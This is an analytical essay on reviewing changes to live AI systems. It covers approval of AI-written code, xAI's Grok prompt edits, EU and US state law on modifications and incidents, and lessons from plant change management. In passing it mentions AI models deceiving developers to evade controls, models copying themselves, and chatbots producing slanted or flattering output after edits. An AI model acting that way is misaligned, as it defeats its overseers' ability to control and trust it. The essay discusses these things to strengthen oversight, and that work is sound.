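Two-person approval requires a second person to approve a change but can't ensure that they read it. This problem is growing as AI writes more software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code.

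The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests and the work of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
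|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. The total number of pull requests also tripled, so roughly nine times as many went unreviewed by a human.

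The reviewers probably had too much to read, as they do not seem to have been especially careless with AI-written changes. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were as likely as the others to get a human review. After the target was announced, they also attracted about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. Late in the study, the company began letting some changes through with only AI review and automatic approval.

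The company reversed a slightly smaller share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, though the researchers warn that these measures miss many defects. It is much less reassuring about tampering, because people reverse a malicious change only after someone notices it.

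The study covers only one company, which put no limit on its developers' use of AI tools, so other companies may see smaller changes. The evidence from open-source software is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organizations. Pull requests with no trace of AI had a steady human review rate of about 80%. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. The review rate fell most clearly among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

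*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by humans and AI received no explicit review before they were closed. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. Access controls should require more checking of changes from people who know a system less well.

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and keep track of the code that humans no longer examine. A human should always review a system prompt edit, because it can affect every user at once. The edit is usually a few lines of ordinary language, so it takes little time to read.

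Companies could also use comprehension audits to check whether approvers understand what they approve. For example, the pharmacy could pick one prompt edit a month and ask the safety lead to explain, without notes, what it changed and why. If she can't, her approvals provide little protection.

### An owner who controls the approvers

Suppose the owner wants the chatbot to recommend the chain's own painkiller, and orders the engineer to write the line and the safety lead to approve it. Both comply to keep their jobs. The system finds two separate accounts, a valid signature and a complete log, so it releases the edit and records it as an authorized change.

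Two-person approval depends on the second person being free to refuse. If the owner can dismiss both people, she can obtain both approvals by herself. She could also have the policy changed so that her approval alone is enough. Google's design is meant to guard against employees who act alone and intruders who steal an employee's account, not to restrain the people who run the company.

A company can require final approval of a change from someone whom the owner can't dismiss alone, such as a member of an independent board committee. Without that requirement, the remaining checks are employees who speak up and outsiders who can see the change.

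xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) says employees can report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. However, xAI has no public whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which scores AI companies on their safety practices. The institute gave xAI's whistleblowing arrangements 1.0 out of 10, against 5.7 for Anthropic's and 5.4 for OpenAI's. The score partly reflects secrecy, because a company got zero on any point for which the institute found no information. But an employee deciding whether to report her boss also needs that information.

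### xAI's published prompts

Publishing the prompt lets outsiders see an edit even if everyone inside the company has approved it. After the South Africa edit in May 2025, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website that shows the date and exact wording of each published change. Anthropic had been publishing the prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024, although Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* called xAI's move a first for a leading AI company.

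According to the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), the collection included the prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3 and the bot on X, as well as text that xAI inserts ahead of its business customers' own prompts. In the institute's 2026 index, only two of the nine companies, xAI and Anthropic, published prompts. Anthropic's published text is also incomplete because it omits the descriptions of the model's tools.

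The arrangement has worked at least once, in July 2025, when xAI announced and published an edit telling Grok 4 to base its answers on independent analysis and not on Musk's opinions, so Willison (2025) could link to the exact change.

xAI's published history of its system prompts failed when outsiders most needed it. Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the history never included one of the lines xAI blamed for that month's antisemitic posts. He noted that xAI updated the history by hand, and urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically. xAI's staff apparently didn't know that the line had returned to the running prompt, so they couldn't have published it by hand. Automatic publication of the text the model receives would have made the line public that night.

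The published prompts for Grok appear to be out of date. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that the collection was last updated on November 18, 2025, although the company had updated other projects that same month. The Future of Life Institute dates the last update to December 2025. xAI may have left the prompts unchanged for about ten months, but it changed them several times in July 2025 alone, so it has more likely stopped publishing the changes.

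Even an up-to-date collection would be incomplete. The files are mostly templates, with gaps that xAI's software fills in when Grok is running, and outsiders can't see what goes into those gaps.

Users can also ask a chatbot to repeat its prompt, but the answer is hard to verify. When a user of Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's $300-a-month version, could not get its prompt, Willison first took this as a sign that xAI was hiding it. He later added that a display fault might be the cause. Another user got a prompt, but Willison thought Grok might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching the web.

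xAI also promised in May 2025 to stop employees from editing prompts without review, and outsiders can check even less of that promise. Its framework of December 2025 describes encryption, role-based access and monitoring, all intended to stop someone from stealing the model. It has no procedure for reviewing prompt edits. Yet the same framework relies on the system prompt to make Grok refuse dangerous requests and to tell it not to deceive users. By xAI's own account, then, an unauthorized edit could disable one of its safeguards. The framework makes "risk owners" responsible for periodic audits, but they answer to xAI.

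### What an independent check would add

An outside auditor could test whether the published prompt is the one in use. The auditor would choose live servers at random and without warning, because if xAI chose them, it could pick servers that run the published prompt. Software would have to separate the fixed instructions in each server's prompt from details that legitimately vary, such as the date. The auditor would then calculate the hash of the fixed instructions and compare it with the hash of the published text.

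This would also work for a company that doesn't want to publish its prompts. It could publish only the hash each time it changed a prompt, which would reveal practically nothing about the wording. In a later dispute, the company could show the text to an investigator, who would recalculate the hash to confirm that the company had not rewritten the prompt since publishing the hash. After the May 2025 incident, xAI could have used such a record to prove what the edit said and when it went in, though an investigator would still have needed the internal log to find out who made it.

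Regulators may receive some prompts directly. The European Union's voluntary code for AI developers calls for companies to include the system prompt in their report on each model, and xAI has signed the part containing this provision. A regulator could compare that copy with the published one. But a report shows the prompt at one moment, and only a continuous record would be likely to catch an edit as short as the South Africa one, which lasted a few hours.

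## What AI law says about urgent and unapproved changes

A regulator with a continuous record of a company's prompts could still act on an edit only if some law applied to it. The American plant rule applies to the change itself and requires an employer to review it before making it. AI laws mostly apply when a company releases a model or when somebody has suffered serious harm, and many changes to a live system involve neither.

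To compare the laws, suppose that a large AI developer's own chatbot undergoes four changes:

- Staff add an approved line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers.
- Staff loosen a safety classifier for three days because it is blocking a hospital's legitimate questions about viruses.
- Staff roll back to last month's model in an emergency.
- An employee rewrites part of the prompt at night without approval.

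### The AI Act's "substantial modification"

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a system classed as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, must put it through a conformity assessment before selling it. This assessment checks the system against the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

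Providers can therefore do some of the work in advance. If the first assessment covered a range of classifier thresholds, staff could later move the threshold within that range without a new assessment. An unplanned loosening that affected compliance would need a new assessment, even if it lasted only three days, because the definition has no exception for temporary or emergency changes. Providers can also plan for rollbacks, and the older version has normally passed its own assessment.

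An instruction to give shorter answers would rarely matter, but one that turned a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants would change the assistant's purpose, whether or not anyone had approved it.

Article 17(1)(a) also requires providers of high-risk systems to have procedures for managing modifications. This is the closest these laws come to requiring management of change, but the article leaves the contents of the procedures largely to the provider.

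These rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Most general chatbots are not high-risk, so even then the definition may not cover any of the four changes.

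### Updating a safety report under the Code of Practice

Since August 2, 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has imposed separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, writes that regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

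A company that signs the safety chapter gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report on each model it releases. In the report, the company explains why the model's "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, are acceptable. The report also includes the system prompt (Measure 7.1).

Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this explanation. Examples include further training, new tools and serious incidents. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. It must then give the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it (Measure 7.7).

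Of the four changes, loosening the classifier is the most likely to trigger this duty. The Code lists filtering as a safety measure, and its glossary treats versions with different safety measures as versions of the same model. The company would therefore struggle to argue that it had changed only a filter and not the model. The word "materially" leaves room for doubt, because the Code gives no number for how much more dangerous content a filter may let through. If the loosening is material, the company has to do the assessment first, even though the change will last only three days.

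Measure 7.6 has no emergency exception either. Appendix 3.4 suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so an urgent change that needs a full assessment could take about a month, though the company may reuse earlier work that is still valid. In the meantime, the company can restrict or withdraw the model, as Measure 4.2 calls for when the risks are unacceptable. The lack of an exception therefore matters most when an urgent fix protects people from one danger but weakens their protection against another.

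Rolling back to an older version would normally need no new assessment, because the company has already justified releasing that version. It might need one if people had since found a way around that version's safeguards.

The line asking for shorter answers doesn't affect the explanation of the risks, but it makes the prompt in the report out of date. It is unclear whether that alone requires an update. If it doesn't, a company must still update the reports on its most capable models every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when a model's capabilities and tendencies haven't changed. The AI Office could therefore have an old prompt for six months or longer.

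These rules are poorly suited to the unapproved edit, since a company can't assess a change it doesn't know about. If the edit raised a systemic risk, the company would presumably have to update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" after finding out, which the Code doesn't define.

### Insider threats and serious incidents

The Code requires protection against insider threats, which it defines mainly as "hostile operations" by people or AI systems with access to sensitive resources. Its examples include senior managers and disgruntled employees. An employee who edits a prompt because he thinks it will help is not hostile, so he probably falls outside the definition.

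Even the measures against hostile insiders mostly address theft of the model. Appendix 4.4 lists background checks, staff training, isolation of models that might copy themselves, and checks for tampering with training data. One of its aims is to reduce sabotage of a model's "training and use", which could include a malicious prompt edit, but the only measure it lists for that aim is checking the training data. The appendix does not require a second person to approve a prompt edit.

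If an edit contributes to serious harm, the company has to report the harm whether or not anyone approved the edit. Measure 9.3 sets the deadline by the type of harm, counting from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
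| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include a root cause analysis.

It is unclear whether a burst of racist replies would count. Offensive replies alone are not on the list, so the company would have to decide whether they broke an EU law that protects fundamental rights. A cautious company could report them anyway, since the Code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

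### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for companies that train "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. These laws would not cover the pharmacy chain in the earlier examples. Illinois closely followed the definitions and structure of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the California text, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is the final New York version.

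| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a "critical safety incident" | Deadline in urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days after discovery (§ 22757.13(c)) | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours after the company knows or reasonably believes it has happened (§ 1422(3)) | 24 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours |

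The Illinois deadlines come from a statement by the Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. In California and New York, the urgent deadline applies if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

All three laws require a transparency report when a company releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. In California and New York, the company may publish the report at the same time as the model (§ 22757.12(c) and § 1421(3)), so the requirement need not delay an urgent change much.

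Neither California nor New York defines "substantially modified". A developer with annual revenue above $500 million has to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it decides when a modification is substantial (§ 22757.12(a)(6) and § 1421(1)(f)). In effect, each large company writes its own test, and few would choose a test that covered adding a line that asks for shorter answers or loosening a filter for three days. A rollback restores a version that normally has its own report already, though it is less clear what happens if that version came out before the law took effect.

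California had considered a broader approach in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes that bill as a stricter version of SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee summarized a draft definition that matches SB 1047 and covered changing a model's capabilities "by any means", including removing safeguards against misuse. Loosening the classifier might well have met that definition.

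### Is a system prompt a model weight?

California and New York list four kinds of critical safety incident. The closest to an unauthorized change is unauthorized access to, modification of, or removal of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury" (§ 22757.11(d)(1) and § 1420(4)(a)). The Illinois General Assembly used the same words in SB 315.

An edit to a system prompt almost certainly doesn't qualify. California and New York define a model weight as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs (§ 22757.11(k) and § 1420(11)). A prompt is ordinary text that training does not adjust, and under the definition it is one of the inputs. Someone could still argue that it serves the same purpose as a weight, because it also affects the outputs.

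Changing a classifier's threshold doesn't qualify either. The threshold is a number, but a person usually sets it. Although the classifier may have weights of its own, it is normally a separate model far below the size at which these laws apply.

Soft prompts are harder to classify. A soft prompt is a series of numbers, adjusted through training, that engineers can use instead of a written prompt. An unauthorized change to one might count, depending on whether a court thought the numbers were "in" the model.

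A prompt edit could still lead to a reportable incident through its consequences. The other three kinds of incident are:

- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

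Suppose the employee's unapproved line makes the chatbot recommend a fatal dose to a customer, who takes it and dies. The line did not change the weights, and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. The California and New York laws would therefore require the company to report the death as a critical safety incident only if "loss of control" included a model following the wrong person's instructions. Neither law defines the phrase, but it more naturally describes a model that its developer can no longer direct, and here the staff could delete the line in minutes. The Code of Practice would require the company to report the death within 10 days.

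Adding system prompts to the definition would not change much by itself, because reporting would still require death or injury. If an employee secretly retrained a model to promote a conspiracy theory, this would clearly be an unauthorized change to the weights, but the company would not have to report it unless someone was physically hurt. For the same reason, the May 2025 Grok edit would probably not have been reportable even if these laws had been in force.

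### When a company breaks its own framework

A company's published framework may restrict it more than the laws' definitions do. California and New York require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (§ 1427). Illinois has the same maximums, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

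If the company had promised in its framework that two people would approve every prompt edit, the employee's edit could therefore put it in breach of the law. Loosening the classifier could do the same if the company had promised a certain level of filtering. But neither California nor New York requires such promises. Both require frameworks to cover protecting unreleased weights from unauthorized modification, but not protecting prompts. A company that promises more also risks more penalties, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague.

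Illinois also requires an annual independent audit starting January 1, 2028. An auditor might discover that staff had bypassed a promised review, though possibly many months later.

The table gives the most likely result for each of the four changes, assuming that no reportable harm follows.

| Change | AI Act, if the system is high-risk | Code of Practice | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
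| Approved prompt line | Nothing | Nothing, though the prompt in the report becomes outdated | Nothing |
| Classifier loosened for three days | New assessment if unplanned and compliance suffers | Assessment and updated report beforehand, if the effect on risk is material | Nothing, unless it breaks the company's framework |
| Emergency rollback | Nothing, if planned for | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
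| Unapproved prompt edit | New assessment if it affects compliance or purpose | Updated report afterwards, if the effect on risk is material | Nothing, unless it breaks the company's framework |

### Expiry dates, late reviews and records

None of these laws requires an expiry date for a temporary change to a live model. The American plant rule at least requires employers to consider how long a change will be needed.

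These laws also set no fixed deadline for reviewing an emergency change after it takes effect. The incident deadlines start only when a company learns of an incident, so a hurried change that does no visible harm never triggers them.

None of them expressly requires a record of who changed a live model. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require automatic logs of events (Article 12) and a description of relevant changes over the system's life (Annex IV). The Code requires a dated changelog explaining how and why a company has updated its Model Report, so a change to the model that doesn't lead to an update of the report won't appear in the changelog.

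A root cause analysis under the Code would be hard to write without knowing who made the edit. The Code also warns that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the company learns of it. This is a good reason to log every edit before any incident occurs, but the Code lets companies decide which records they need. State laws require much less. A report in California or New York needs only the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Illinois requires the same items, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

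New York might be able to require such a record without a new statute. Section 1429 of the RAISE Act lets the office that administers the Act make rules and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. California's annual review of its definitions, first due by January 1, 2027, covers which models and companies the law applies to, but not what counts as a critical safety incident (§ 22757.14(a)).

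## Do the plant rules carry over to AI?

None of the AI laws requires a developer to review every change to a live system before making it, as American law requires of a chemical plant. Anyone who wants developers to do it anyway has to argue from the plants' experience, roughly as follows:

1. Changes cause a large share of failures, both on plants and in AI systems.
2. There is an original standard that a reviewer can hold a change to.
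3. A reviewer can foresee what a change will do.
4. If a change goes wrong, reversing it restores safety.
5. The review is worth the delay.

If all five premises are true, an AI company should treat a prompt edit much as a refinery treats a new type of valve. People who prefer to release changes quickly, monitor them and roll back the bad ones can doubt that reviewers foresee much, or that review is worth the delay. But they need rollback to work even more than plant engineers do, because it is their main protection.

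### How many failures start with a change?

France's ARIA database, one of the largest collections of industrial accident records, covers more than 66,000 events, about 7,000 of them outside France. BARPI, the government bureau that runs it, concludes that companies often analyze changes too little or not at all, "resulting in numerous accidents", but doesn't say how many.

ARIA's coding makes such a figure hard to produce. BARPI knows the root causes of only 35% of the 2025 accidents at regulated sites, according to its *Inventaire des incidents et accidents technologiques survenus en 2025* (2026). Its chart sorts those causes into nine groups, such as training and choice of equipment, but has no group for modifications. *L'analyse des incidents et des accidents* (Xhaard-Bollon, 2025), a guide to the coding, mentions modifications only in a question about whether the site updated its risk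 analysis after a technical or organizational change. An accident that followed a badly reviewed change could therefore be coded under equipment, procedures or training.

Counts from ARIA also depend on who reports. In 2025 BARPI recorded nearly 25% more events at regulated sites, after a campaign that reminded companies of their duty to report. Its *Accidentologie des automatismes industriels* (2020), a study of 326 accidents involving valves, pumps and similar equipment, warns that ARIA is a record of events and not a statistical database.

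The nuclear industry has better numbers. In *Analysis of Events related to Modifications of Nuclear Power Plants*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Zerger (2012) searched reports up to the end of 2009 for events involving permanent or temporary modifications.

| Source of the reports | Reports screened | Reports involving a modification |
|---|---|---|
| International Reporting System | 1,160 | 133 (11%) |
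| US reports since 1995 | 817 | 250 (31%) |
| French database | Not stated | 267 |
| German database | Not stated | 119 |

American reactors may have had more trouble with modifications, but the gap between 11% and 31% more likely comes from differences in what each system collects. Of the 133 international events, 41% went wrong in the design of the modification, 29% when workers carried it out and 11% in the tests.

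Gambetti, Casalli and Chisari (2013), who work on safety at the Italian oil company Eni, give a much higher figure in *Why Sometimes May be Neglected Management of Change?* They repeat a claim that 80% of all large incidents trace back to failures in management of change, but don't name the study it comes from. Such a figure depends heavily on what counts as a change. Their paper treats corrosion, erosion and metal fatigue as changes that happen by themselves, and cites British research that blames such ageing for 96 major leaks in the EU between 1980 and 2006, about 30% of those reported. A study that counted ageing as change would get a much larger share than one that counted only deliberate changes.

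For AI services, most of the evidence in the earlier cases comes from companies' own reviews. Anthropic's reviews of 2025 and 2026 are the most useful here because its engineers started from users' complaints and worked back to the causes. They found six faults, each of which began or became much worse after a change by the company's own staff. Both of Cloudflare's outages in late 2025 also started with a setting its engineers had sent to the whole network. Six faults and two outages, from two companies that chose to publish, are far too few to calculate a meaningful percentage, but they suggest that the premise is as true of AI services as of plants.

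### Why a share of accidents is not a risk per change

Suppose two plants each had ten accidents in a decade, and changes caused five of the ten at each plant. If one plant made 500 changes in that time and the other made 50,000, the risk of an accident per change was 1 in 100 at the first and 1 in 10,000 at the second, even though changes caused half the accidents at both. Calculating that risk requires counting the changes that went well, and accident databases don't contain those.

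Mechanical parts accounted for 41% of the international events and electrical parts for 22%, but Zerger warns that this does not mean mechanical modifications are more likely to fail. He did not have the number of modifications of each kind, which he would have needed to compare their failure rates.

Gambetti and colleagues cite another unnamed study that would supply the missing count. It found about 50 to 100 changes in every 1,000 work orders, of which perhaps five to ten were potentially high-risk. Suppose that this study and the 80% claim are both right, that every large incident comes from some work order, and that 100 orders in 1,000 are changes. The changes then cause 80% of the incidents and the other 900 jobs cause 20%, so a change is

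(0.80 / 100) ÷ (0.20 / 900) = 36

times as dangerous as a routine job. With 50 changes in 1,000, the answer is 76. Either would be an excellent reason to review changes. However, a pipe can corrode through without anyone having filed a work order, and nothing suggests that the two studies looked at the same sites. The calculation mainly shows which numbers a company would have to collect. An AI developer could collect them quite easily, since its software can log every edit.

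The share of accidents caused by changes also leaves out the accidents that changes prevented. If the pharmacy chain had never edited its chatbot's prompt, it would have had no faults from prompt edits, but the chatbot would still be recommending dangerous doses of painkiller.

So the accident figures are a good reason to look at recent changes first when something breaks, and to review changes in some way. But a company can't work out from them how much review a particular edit needs.

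### What standard would a reviewer use?

A plant reviewer compares a change with the design basis. Zerger adds that staff should check the finished work against the original requirements rather than later documents, which can contain new errors.

An AI developer can write down how its model should behave, but many of the things the developer cares about are hard to state precisely. Whether a relief valve opens at its set pressure is a clear yes or no, while two sensible reviewers can disagree about whether an answer is flattering.

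Test scores are more exact, but someone still has to decide what score is good enough. OpenAI had not published a minimum score for its GPT-6 Luna update of October 2026.

Developers often compare a new version with the one before, but the result depends on the baseline. On factual errors, the Luna update was worse than the version it replaced but better than the August model. Small losses can also add up. If a company accepts any update that scores no more than 1% below the last one, ten updates in a row could lower the score by almost 10% (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904), even though each passed its review. Zerger's advice carries over well here, because a company that also compared every update with its original test results would notice the decline.

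A defender of plant-style rules could fairly object that plants have the same problem. Perhaps nobody wrote down why the designers chose a piston pump, and the British Standard that applied to Flixborough left the meaning of "design pressure" unclear. But plant standards are most useful where they cover one hazard at a time, which suggests a partial answer for AI. The pharmacy's pharmacists could write a test of 500 questions about doses alone, approve the correct answers, and require every new prompt to pass the test before release.

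Such a list would be a real standard for doses, but nobody could write one that covered the rest of the chatbot's behavior. Before May 2025, a reviewer at xAI would have had no reason to test whether Grok brought up South Africa when someone asked about a baseball player's salary.

### Can a reviewer foresee the effects?

The sideways force on the bellows at Flixborough was *PAe*/*L*, so halving the offset *e* between the two openings would have halved the force. An engineer who knew the formula could have worked this out before anyone cut the pipe.

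No comparable formula predicts how the wording of a prompt will affect a model's answers. Anthropic had to remove lines from the prompt and measure the difference to learn that a request for shorter answers had made Claude Code worse.

The same prompt text can also have different effects in different contexts. The outdated lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts had presumably been used before without producing such posts. Plants have a milder version of this problem. Zerger wants a modification that worked in one reactor to be checked just as thoroughly for the next, because the two units may differ in equipment or operating conditions. A company that reuses an old prompt line with a new model has at least as much reason to repeat its checks.

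Reviewers are much better at judging an edit's purpose than at predicting its side effects. A colleague could have spotted the problem with the line that told Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump in two minutes, without an experiment. This is probably the strongest reason to have a second person read every prompt edit, even if reviewers can rarely foresee side effects.

Plant reviewers also fail to foresee some faults. Faulty design was the largest group in Zerger's international sample, and the failures took about four years on average to discover. That average is rough because only 69 reports dated the modification. Many of the faults presumably sat in standby equipment, where they would show up only in a test or an emergency. In one case, workers removing an unconnected wire from a junction box accidentally cut the wire next to it, and an emergency cooling pump later failed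 to start from the control room. Nobody had thought of the removal as a modification, so nobody had reviewed it or tested the circuit afterwards.

Plants make up for this by testing. Zerger recommends testing connected systems as well as the modified part, under conditions as close as possible to real operation and real accidents. For new software, he wants testers to consider every possible combination of inputs. That may be feasible for a controller with a few sensors, but not for a chatbot. With a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible strings of 20 words.

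AI developers do have an advantage, because they can copy the entire system and run thousands of conversations on the copy without endangering anyone. The investigators at Flixborough had to rebuild a pipe in the ruins to find out how it behaved. It therefore makes sense for people reviewing an AI change to spend less time predicting its effects and more time agreeing on the tests, what result would stop the release, and who will monitor the system afterwards.

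### What reversal can't restore

AI systems look much safer to change than plants because a bad change can be reversed faster. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, which is far less time than it takes to replace a reactor.

But restoring a system's old settings does not undo what happened while the new ones were in use. Clarke, the insurance engineer, gives the example of furnace tubes, which wear out much faster at temperatures even slightly above the recommended level. At many sites an operator can change certain process limits with hardly any review, and nothing alarming happens at the time. If the operator raises the temperature and lowers it again a month later, the gauges look normal, but the tubes have permanently lost part of their life. Similarly, editing an AI system's prompt can't bring back a customer's deleted records, or undo what happened to someone who stopped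 taking a medicine because a chatbot approved.

An accident can also make it impossible to reverse a temporary change. BARPI describes a Japanese refinery where an automatic valve was supposed to cut off the gas in an earthquake. The valve's controls had been having problems, so it had been locked open, and a temporary procedure relied on staff to close it by hand until it was repaired. When the March 2011 earthquake struck, a storage tank collapsed onto a pipe, liquefied gas spread across the ground, and nobody could reach the valve. The fire brought down most of the 17 tanks and caused five large explosions, one with a fireball 600 meters across.

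The time it takes to notice a fault usually matters more than the time it takes to reverse it. If a service handles *N* conversations an hour and a fault spoils a fraction *f* of them, the number of spoiled conversations is

*N* × *f* × (hours to notice + hours to undo).

A quick reversal helped Cloudflare a lot, since its alarms went off within minutes. Anthropic took 30 days to begin fixing its misdirected requests in 2025, and a quick reversal would have shortened that delay only slightly, because for most of that time nobody knew what to roll back.

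Monitoring and rollback therefore work well for faults that produce errors or many complaints, but badly for faults that make answers slightly worse or that harm people who don't realize the chatbot caused the harm.

### Is the review worth the delay?

Reviewing the bypass at Flixborough would have meant losing a few days of production and would have endangered nobody. The bypass lasted two months before it failed, whereas an edit to a large chatbot with 10 million conversations a day reaches about 7,000 of them in its first minute.

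That speed looks like an argument for caution, but it applies equally to a correction. If the chatbot already has a harmful fault, every hour of review leaves the fault running at the same enormous scale. The comparison is the same as for an emergency change, with *T* for the hours of review and *p* for the chance of a fault that the review would catch. Let the known fault harm a fraction *a* of conversations, and let the new one harm a fraction *b* for *S* hours before somebody notices and reverses it. If the two harms are equally serious, releasing first is better when

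*a* × *N* × *T* > *p* × *b* × *N* × *S*,

and *N* cancels. A large audience raises the stakes on both sides without favoring either.

It matters how quickly someone would notice and reverse a new fault, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company's AI system has 10 million conversations a day, and a known fault affects 1 in 1,000 of them. Waiting a day for a review of the fix would harm 10,000 conversations. Suppose also that the fix has a 1 in 10 chance of introducing a fault that affects 1 conversation in 100. If someone would notice and reverse that fault after 12 hours, releasing the fix before the review would harm an expected 5,000 conversations, so the company should release first. If the fault would go unnoticed for five weeks, the expected harm would be 350,000 conversations, so the company should wait for the review.

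Someone who favors fast release could point out that *p* counts only faults the review would catch. If reviewers foresee side effects as poorly as Anthropic's experience suggests, *p* is small and a long review mostly delays the release. This argument is strong against reviews that consist of meetings but weaker against those that consist of tests, and it does not apply to an edit whose purpose is plainly bad.

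Slow reviews can also lead people to make changes without review, a problem plant engineers know well. Clarke has seen companies require a full hazard study for every change and end up with huge backlogs, while small changes went ahead with no scrutiny. Gambetti and colleagues describe the same problem inside an oil company, where every affected department has to meet and every document has to be circulated for approval, until frustrated staff avoid the formal process. Both accounts rest on experience rather than measurement, but they agree, and neither comes from an opponent of change control.

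A strict rule can therefore catch fewer faults than a lenient one. To use made-up numbers again, if a thorough review catches 80% of faults but staff send only half their edits through it, it catches 40% overall. A short review that catches half the faults in 95% of edits catches about 48%. Access controls can keep people from bypassing the review, but they can't stop people from putting off a needed correction because the paperwork is too much trouble.

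### Control every edit, or release fast and watch?

The case for plant-style control is strongest when faults are hard to see and harm can't be reversed. Supporters can also point out that an AI system has very little redundancy. A nuclear plant has several separate safety systems so that one mistake won't disable them all, and Zerger recommends trying a modification on one before changing the others. A chatbot may serve every user from the same prompt, so one bad line affects them all at once.

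Those who favor fast release can reply that real use exposes faults that no review finds, as when OpenAI had to withdraw its GPT-4o update despite its checks before launch. They can add that a company practiced in releasing small changes will release corrections faster, and that the cause of a failure is easier to trace when changes are small.

A staged rollout addresses much of both arguments and closely resembles Zerger's advice about redundant systems. Its drawback is that the known fault continues for everyone who hasn't yet received the correction. In the example above, an hour's trial on 1% of users would mean about 400 more conversations with the old fault. That is worthwhile if the trial reveals a new fault that would otherwise do 5,000 conversations' worth of expected harm. But a trial helps only if the new fault becomes apparent within the hour, so the remaining disagreement is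 about faults that nobody notices.

For those, the more promising plant practice is to vary the review with the hazard. Clarke has found that a hazard-based points system often works better than a fixed list of which changes need which analysis. An AI company could add points if an edit weakens a protection, reaches every user at once, could cause faults that monitoring would miss, or could cause harm that a rollback would not repair. A line added at two in the morning to make the model refuse questions about doses would score low on most of these and could go out after a colleague had read it. Loosening a filter on questions about viruses would score high on nearly all of them and should wait for tests, even if the change is meant to last only three days.

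The risks of style edits are easy to underestimate. A line asking for shorter answers is roughly the edit that lowered Claude Code's quality, but an engineer in a hurry would give it no points for hidden faults. Clarke particularly emphasizes who decides how much analysis a change gets. At an AI company, the person who wrote the edit should not make that decision.
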